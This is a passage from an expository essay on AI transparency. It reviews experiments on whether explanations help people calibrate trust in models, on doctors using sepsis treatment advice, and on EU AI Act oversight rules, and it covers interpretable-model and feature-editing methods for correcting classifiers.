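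The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model had to guess its prediction for each of 12 apartments, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But they didn't rely on it more, since their own estimates for the ten ordinary apartments were no closer to the model's. Relying on it more would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than its users on average. In the second experiment, which had 750 participants and prices cut to a tenth, there was no difference in confidence either.

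The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. In both experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not. They followed the model more closely when it was badly wrong but no more closely when it was right, so they were worse at distinguishing its good predictions from its bad ones.

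The third experiment asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. A person who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. There was no significant difference in this measure between the readable two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

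Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that having to price it first made them look at it. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. This result fits the suspicion and suggests that warning people about unusual cases may help them calibrate their trust more than showing them how the model works.

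The researchers themselves saw in the weights that the model gave a large bonus for bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. Someone who has time to look for faults can find them in a readable model, but people pricing one apartment after another apparently do not.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Many earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a model's advice came with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the model was much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the model, but the model alone scored 87.0%. When the model is that much more accurate, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often, as in the second row of the table above.

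Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as good as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In the review tasks, participants earned five cents for every right answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the model. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, a single percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

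On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the predicted answer. On none of the three tasks did any form of explanation improve scores significantly over showing just the answer and confidence. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so it helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

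The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the model's mistakes on this task were ones people rarely made on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw obvious errors and became more careful.

They also tried to reduce the excess agreement with adaptive explanations. When the model's confidence was low, these gave reasons for its two most likely answers instead of only the first. People then agreed with the model less often when it was uncertain, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

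Participants still liked the better explanations. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations based on the researcher's highlights called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. A developer who relied on such ratings would conclude that the explanations had worked.

### Later trials and pooled results

Later experiments mostly had similar results. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes two experiments in which confidence scores improved the calibration of trust but explanations did not. The confidence scores did not make decisions more accurate, however. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment that found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples, or both improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone.

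Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct. People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their behaviour. Written explanations improved the accuracy of decisions by making people follow the advice more often, regardless of whether it was right. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, every four extra acceptances included on average three right answers and one wrong one.

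Meta-analyses of task performance fit this pattern. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the type of explanation made little difference. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found no additional effect of explanations over predictions alone.

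There are exceptions. *Explain To Decide* mentions experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the problems were complex, and *In Search of Verifiability* cites studies in which explanations led people to rely on advice appropriately. The difference may depend on how easily a person can use the explanation to check the answer. In work that Mishra and colleagues review, people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim for themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation. For example, highlighting words in a beer review shows which ones influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the model was right.

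Most participants in the larger experiments were online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. Experts who are accountable for their decisions, such as doctors, may use explanations differently. For ordinary users, there is little evidence that explaining each answer leads them to trust the right ones. The case for explanations is stronger when someone has to decide whether to use a model at all, as in the newsgroup experiment.

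### Whether a good record is enough

Explanations often fail to calibrate trust, so perhaps people should rely on something else. Shen argues that trust does not require insight into a model. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust it. People also bet on chess players whose reasoning they can't follow.

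Shen treats a model as a tool that turns inputs into outputs. To trust it is to expect it to succeed at a particular job, which Shen calls a trust contract. The contract specifies the tasks, the kind of inputs the model will receive and what counts as success. How far a model deserves trust is then a probability:

P(success on the contract | evidence about the model's behaviour)

Explanations of how a model works and test results are different kinds of evidence. Anyone who can run the model at will can test it on the tasks in the contract, so in Shen's view they don't need to look inside it. But understanding how something works is often not enough without tests. Programmers test complex programs even after reading every line, and medical regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work.

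Relying on a model's record is a problem when test cases are scarce, because the record covers only conditions like those already tested. Shen gives the example of early medical models, whose developers tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Developers who have no data from the second hospital must infer how the model will behave there, and knowing what it relies on helps. If they know that it uses hospital markers, as the pneumonia model did, they can predict that it will fail elsewhere before it misdiagnoses anyone. Shen accepts much of this, granting that insight can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when nobody can specify the contract fully. The remaining disagreement is over whether insight is necessary or merely useful.

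Readable models don't always help in this way. D'Amour and colleagues built genetic predictors with readable weights, but they still had to test them on a new group of people to see how much the predictors differed.

A record can also mislead because of how it is summarised. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluate 15 language models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and argue that the average success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. One of their measures is consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40 has the same 60% success rate as an agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task. The first agent has a consistency of 1, and a user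 can learn which tasks to give it. The second has a consistency of 0.2² = 0.04, and a user cannot predict whether an attempt will succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. These tests still observe behaviour from the outside, so they show the limits of a poor record but not that transparency is the remedy.

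Developers may be unable to collect a long enough record to show that a system's disasters are sufficiently rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If failures occurred at exactly that rate, three billion hours would pass without one about 5% of the time, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Testers would therefore need roughly three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a system met the target. No developer can run such a test before putting a system into use, so confidence has to come partly from other evidence, which could include knowledge of how the system works.

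## Whether doctors, the public and regulators accept opaque systems

According to Claim 2, opacity also hampers acceptance. Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey recorded only what physicians said they wanted from a computer consultant. Researchers have since given intensive care doctors computer advice and recorded what the doctors then prescribed. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

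### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can lower blood pressure dangerously. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) describe the traditional approach of giving fluids first, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, and starting vasopressors if the pressure stays too low. Specialists still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. Developers can check an X-ray classifier against confirmed diagnoses, but there is no list of correct sepsis doses to check a system against.

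Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician, an RL agent for treating sepsis, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from hospital records of doctors' past decisions and never tried out a treatment on a patient. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained it on newer records and explain how it works in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. A clustering algorithm sorts four-hour blocks of the records into 750 groups with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other features, and each group is one state. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

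The reward depends on whether the patient lives. Returns range from −100 to +100, and Komorowski and colleagues define the agent's aim as maximising expected survival over 90 days. If survival earns 100 and death −100, then without discounting, a treatment after which 90% of patients survive has a Q-value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The agent finds its policy by policy iteration, which estimates the Q-values under the current policy, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

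The AI Clinician is opaque in a different way from a deep network. Anyone can read its policy, which is a table with one recommended treatment for each state. But each state combines 48 features, and each Q-value summarizes what later happened to similar patients, so a doctor can't see from the table why one dose should be better than another.

Nobody could observe how the patients in the records would have fared under the policy, because their doctors had often treated them differently. The developers therefore estimated its value by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have:

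value = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is patient i's return and wᵢ is that patient's weight. Suppose three patients have returns of 100, −100 and −100, and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The estimated value is 90 − 10 = 80, even though two of the three died. The third death does not count because that patient's doctors did something quite different from what the policy recommends.

The original AI Clinician scored between 80 and 90 on this measure, and the retrained version scored 83.8. But a few patients with large weights can dominate this kind of estimate. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that biases in the weighting may also explain why the recommendations often differ from what doctors consider good practice.

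Habli and colleagues point out other reasons for doctors to be wary. The policy uses only the current state, so it could recommend sudden changes in the vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Hospital records also leave out unmeasured fluid loss, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

### Prescribing with and without explanations

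If opacity were the main obstacle to acceptance, doctors should follow the AI Clinician more closely when its advice comes with an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, using 86 intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician, trained on data from 17,083 patients. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice.

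In the other 12 cases, doctors saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Every doctor experienced all four conditions, but with different patients, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for the same patient under different conditions.

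| Additional information | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to prescriptions based on the patient's data alone. They were significant when doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation did not increase the advice's influence. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it shows how far the prescriptions moved but not whether they improved.

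The doctors rated the explanations poorly, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice.

However, these explanations listed only the five features on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. A doctor could see from this why the system grouped the patient with certain others, but not why a particular dose should improve survival in that group. Some doctors also said the listed features made no physiological sense. The experiment is good evidence that doctors will act on an opaque system's advice without an explanation, but weak evidence about how a better explanation could affect their decisions.

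### Following part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues used their retrained AI Clinician to study how doctors reach such decisions. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients, and picked cases in which the system disagreed with what most doctors had done. Participants got no advice for the first patient and a recommendation in words for the second. For the third they also got a chart of the features that had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth they got a ranking of five alternative treatments.

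On a seven-point scale, participants rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the explanations on behaviour. The conditions also always came in the same order, so familiarity with the system may have raised the later ratings.

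In the recordings, seven participants ignored the system and two followed at least part of its advice every time. Three either took a recommendation whole or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own judgement. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. One agreed to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had not yet had any fluids and decided to give some as well. Others accepted a drug but changed the dose, or put off part of the treatment to see how the patient responded.

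Many of their objections had little to do with opacity. Some participants found the fluid doses the system worked with absurdly small, and one compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted a bedside test, such as raising the patient's legs or an ultrasound scan, to get information the system lacked. An explanation could show them that this information was missing but could not supply it. Eight expected the system to agree with treatment guidelines.

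When participants discussed what would make them trust the system in general, several mentioned published evidence, and some wanted a randomised trial. Doctors in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues also rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than observational evidence, at 3.33 against 3.01 out of 5. These findings support Shen's view that people can base their trust on a good record. Such a record is hard to obtain, because doctors want a successful trial before they follow the advice, but a trial can't show how good the advice is unless they follow it. Partial acceptance also complicates a trial, since a doctor who gives the recommended drug at half the recommended dose has neither followed nor rejected the advice.

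### Improving on poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such partial acceptance leads to good decisions. The system used a transformer, a type of neural network, to turn each patient's record into a list of numbers, and used these to find the 100 most similar cases. It then compared death rates among those cases for 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment and recommended the combination with the lowest rate. The model was not trained by reinforcement learning.

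The researchers used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the model's policy on 6,928 patients not used in training, and it did better than the doctors' own decisions. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems and for those for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. These complex cases are also the ones in which doctors would most want help.

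The experiment used six complex cases. A panel of five experts rated every possible treatment for each case, and the researchers called the highest-rated ones optimal. They then assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

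| Advice | Optimal treatments chosen | Optimal treatments if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. But no kind of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice. The rise from 47.1% to 56.3% is promising but could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

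The physicians improved on poor recommendations mainly by adjusting them. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid and counted a choice as adjacent if it was one step from the recommendation, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of none. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice. When it was good, 21.3% were adjacent, compared with 48.7% without advice. With poor recommendations, adjacent choices were also much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

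However, some physicians did not catch the poor advice. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some physicians who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained about opposing recommendations given with similar confidence. Seeing more of the model's options therefore did not help these physicians, although the experiment did not test explanations of the model's reasoning.

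### Catching unsafe advice

A doctor who adjusts a slightly poor dose may still fail to stop a dangerous one. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this in a simulated hospital ward with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model, and made two of the six unsafe by setting the doses extremely high or low.

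The physicians saw each recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation suited to an RL system: how far the Q-value of the recommended dose exceeded those of the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. They then had to say whether they would stop the system from giving the dose automatically.

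Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. The paper's abstract puts the rejection of unsafe advice at 92%, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. Physicians had requested such an opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so a request doesn't always mean they had noticed the danger.

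In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe advice. Doctors on a ward seldom judge a system's advice alone, so a colleague's confidence in the system can affect whether they accept its advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reported where 19 of the same 38 physicians looked. Their eyes rested on the system's screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size.

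The physicians apparently recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge. But the explanations could hardly have helped, since each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment also had no group without explanations. The results show that most doctors catch extreme errors when they have no time pressure and only one patient to think about. Their success rate with less obvious errors could well be lower.

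### Responsibility for the decision

Doctors also have to answer for what they prescribe. Habli and colleagues start from two conditions that philosophers traditionally set for holding someone responsible. The person must control what they do and understand it well enough to foresee the likely consequences. A doctor who uses the AI Clinician makes the final decision, but doesn't control how the system interprets the patient's data and can't follow how it arrived at a dose. The developers and safety engineers don't fully meet the conditions either, because they can't foresee every situation on a ward.

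Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in this. Doctors can work out the best treatment themselves, in which case the system adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly and give up still more control and understanding. The physicians in the 2026 experiment took a middle course by treating a recommendation as a reason to reconsider and then changing it. They could defend the resulting treatment on medical grounds without knowing how the model worked. But it remains unproven that they decided better than they would have alone, so the system may still add little.

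### What the public values

Patients may judge opaque systems differently from doctors. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants valued interpretability in many applications, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or when a system allocated something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, particularly in those same situations.

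The public thus prefers systems people can understand, but would accept an opaque one if it were more accurate. As in the 1981 survey, these are stated preferences, and a patient who has been harmed may care more about the reasons for a decision than someone answering a questionnaire.

People also reject accurate systems for other reasons. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. Nagendran and colleagues cite research that links this reluctance to the beliefs that algorithms are hard to understand and that human decisions are easy to understand. The second belief may well be an illusion, since a patient who prefers a doctor's judgement to a computer's may not know how the doctor reaches a decision either.

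Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found a way to reduce this reluctance without explaining the model. Participants were paid to predict students' test scores accurately, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts. Even a small permitted adjustment had this effect, and allowing a larger one made little further difference. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also performed better, because more of them used the model.

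Adjusting a forecast gives people some control over the result but no insight into the model. The clinicians who negotiated with the AI Clinician had the same kind of control, and they rated its recommendations more useful than the other participants did (4.6 versus 2.8 out of 7). But they were not randomly assigned to negotiate, so they may have thought better of the system from the start.

### What regulators require

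A regulator has to decide whether a system may be used, usually without seeing the cases in which it will give advice. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration treats systems that recommend treatments, such as the AI Clinician, as medical devices. Festor and colleagues write that regulators expect the makers of such software to state its intended purpose clearly. A maker could, for instance, specify that a system is only for junior doctors who can call on a senior colleague.

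The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest general duties to high-risk systems, which in the original Act include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.

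Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

Neither article requires that a person be able to follow every step of the model's calculation, so an opaque model might comply if it came with good documentation and its users could interpret its recommendations. The simulation suggests a weakness in relying on oversight, since physicians who could have stopped every unsafe dose still let 17% of them through.

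These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover.

Safety engineers can also justify a system's use with a safety case, a document in which the developers argue, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. It makes their assumptions visible, which is a kind of transparency even if the model remains opaque. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written once, before a system goes into use, is not enough for a system like the AI Clinician. Treatments change, and doctors change their habits when they work with the system, so the original assumptions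 may stop being true. They want developers to keep collecting evidence from clinical practice and to revise the safety case as they do.

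## How seeing into a classifier helps to correct it

The argument's third claim is that opaque models are harder to correct. To correct a model, someone has to notice the fault, locate its cause, change the model, and check that the change removed the fault without adding new ones.

The steps in correcting a model depend on transparency to different degrees. People can notice a fault when the model fails, as a pneumonia detector might on X-rays from a new hospital. They can also change a model without understanding it, by retraining it on different data. Locating the cause requires some transparency because people must find out what the model relies on, though altering the inputs may be enough, as it was with the source tag on the horse pictures. To check the repair, people need either test data on which the faulty and repaired models would behave differently or a view of what the repaired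 model relies on.

### Editing a readable model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its models, a set of if-then rules learned from patient records, included a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would deprive them of the treatment that had made their risk look low.

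Caruana and colleagues returned to these records with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up separate terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which the terms can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A doctor can view every curve as a graph and every pair as a coloured grid. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. On test patients it had an AUC of 0.857, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Its readability did not reduce its accuracy on this task, since logistic regression, a simpler linear method, reached 0.843, and random forests, a more complex and opaque one, reached 0.846.

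The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone who looked at the graph for asthma could see it. An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Suppose g gives the logarithm of the odds and asthma lowers the score by 0.3. A patient with asthma and a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. Adding back the 0.3 multiplies the odds by e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, which makes them 0.15 and the risk 13%. If the editor changes only the value for patients with asthma, everyone else's prediction stays the same.

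A reader still has to recognize what is wrong with the graph. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing those terms. Some patients with asthma will also have wheezing or chronic lung disease on record, so deleting the asthma term may leave part of its effect in the terms for those conditions.

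Checking the repair is harder than making it. Patients with asthma in the test data also died less often, so the repaired model would probably score slightly worse on them. Better data would have to come from patients who did not get the extra care, and withholding it would be unethical. Engineers therefore cannot use test scores to choose between the two versions, and have to check the repair by reading the model and applying medical knowledge. The choice also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a later talk that the unrepaired model is the right one for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive.

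### Letting users correct the reasons

Users of a learning system can normally correct it only by giving it the right answer. With a mail filter, for example, they can move a message to another folder but can't tell the filter that it relied on the wrong word. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed an exchange in which the system shows users how it made each prediction and users explain their corrections to the system.

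Kulesza and colleagues compared a prototype with a traditional learning system. Participants who used the prototype understood it 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Gorry had called for this kind of correction in 1973.

However, "up to twice" is the best case, and the prototype gave people more control as well as more insight. The comparison is therefore evidence for the two together, and doesn't show how much explanations would help someone who could only relabel examples.

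### Penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has too many weights for a person to edit one by one. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the training instead. A person marks the parts of a training example that should not matter, and training then penalises the network for being sensitive to them. Training minimises the following quantity, called the loss:

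L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part of the loss is standard. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and the loss falls as the network gives the right class a higher probability ŷₙₖ. The last part, also standard, keeps the weights θᵢ small. In the middle part, which is new, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked input j of example n as irrelevant and 0 if not, and the derivative measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that input. With λ₁ = 1,000, a derivative of 0.02 at a marked pixel adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss, while the same derivative at an unmarked pixel adds nothing.

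Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They placed a small grey patch in one corner of each training picture, with a shade that depended on the digit, but they chose the shades at random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. The same design scored 96% on a test without patches, and it reached that level again when the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant.

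Marking examples takes work. On a set of tiny artificial images, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another, but 50 were enough if every training step included marked examples.

Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers normally tune such settings on data held back from training, but if that data contains the same patches, the faulty network will do well on it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equally large.

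The main limitation is that people can mark only the shortcuts they know about, and heatmaps often fail to reveal unknown ones. Ross and colleagues partly get around this by training a network, automatically marking the inputs it was most sensitive to, training another network that has to avoid them, and repeating. An expert then chooses among networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits, the second network matched the score without patches, but some later ones started using the patches again, so the expert still has to check what each network relies on.

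### Overriding a wrong concept

A marked pixel says where a network should not look, but a radiologist is more likely to object that a shadow on an X-ray isn't a bone spur. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed classifiers that allow this kind of objection. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into a short list of concepts that people chose in advance, and a second part, f, uses nothing but this list to make the prediction:

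ŷ = f(g(x))

If the radiologist changes "bone spur" from present to absent, f calculates a new prediction from the corrected list.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. Koh and colleagues used ten concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The best concept models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. In identifying 200 bird species, the best concept model, which used 112 concepts, was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

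Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the error on the X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, not from a radiologist, so the result shows what a user who always corrects concepts accurately could achieve. Real users would sometimes replace a correct value with a wrong one.

Overrides can also fail because of how developers train the model. When both parts learn together, a weight λ determines how much the concepts count relative to the final prediction. With λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, the model's concepts no longer matched the real ones well, and entering the true values slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same two kinds of data, also reports that its results depend heavily on this weight. A unit labelled "bone spur" may therefore represent something else,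 in which case the model only looks transparent.

Overriding a concept corrects one prediction but doesn't change the model, so the next X-ray with the same misleading shadow will produce the same mistake. To make the correction last, someone would have to collect the overrides and retrain the model on them.

The design offers some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the best concept models still misclassified 48.2%. Because several species share a concept such as wing colour, it appears against several backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. However, Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

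### Deleting unwanted internal features

Concept bottlenecks require people to choose and label the concepts before training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for concepts in a language model that has already learned its own. Single units are of little use for this because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite the activity x at one point in the model as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

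x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. For any given text, most fᵢ(x) are zero. The error ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which was 1% to 15% of the variation in x.

The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's output most. The effect of a feature is m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is −ln 0.6 + ln 0.9 ≈ 0.41. Gradients give a quick estimate of this for all features.
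2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little more on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that used biographies to tell professors from nurses. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They found 67 influential features and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

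| Classifier | Right about profession | Prediction matches gender | Right about profession in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features deleted, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

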